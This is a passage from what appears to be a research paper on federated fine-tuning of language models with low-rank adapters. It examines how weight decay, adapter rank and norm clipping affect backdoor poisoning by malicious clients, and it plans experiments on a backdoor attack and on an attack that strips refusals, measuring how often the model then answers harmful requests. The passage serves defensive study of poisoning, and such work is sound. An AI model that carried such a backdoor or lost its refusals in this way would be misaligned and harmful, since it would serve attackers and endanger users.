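Ye and colleagues trained with AdamW, which adjusts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients, so a learning rate of 0.15 for ordinary gradient descent has no direct equivalent. Their clients also did much less local work, taking ten steps where ten local epochs would take 310. With a batch size of 16, those ten steps cover 160 of a client's 500 examples.

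Weight decay has a different effect on an adapter. It shrinks $A$ and $B$ towards zero, which moves the model back towards its original state. This could weaken a backdoor, but it could also remove what the model has learned from honest clients.

Changing the rank $r$ can also change the strength of the adapter. If $a$ stays at 64, raising the rank from 8 to 32 lowers the factor $a/r$ from 8 to 2. A test of rank should therefore keep $a/r$ constant, or it will mix the effects of rank and strength.

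Norm clipping also works differently on adapters, because the model changes by the product of the two matrices, $A$ and $B$. Doubling both matrices doubles the norm of the adapter's parameters but quadruples the adapter's effect on the model. An operator who clips adapter updates should also measure how much the product changes.

A first test for a language model could use three learning rates, three numbers of local steps and three ranks, for a total of 27 configurations. Testing each configuration against one backdoor and one attack on refusals takes 54 runs per seed under plain averaging. For the attack on refusals, the operator can measure the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of the attack success rate, and count the rounds of honest training needed to bring that share back down.
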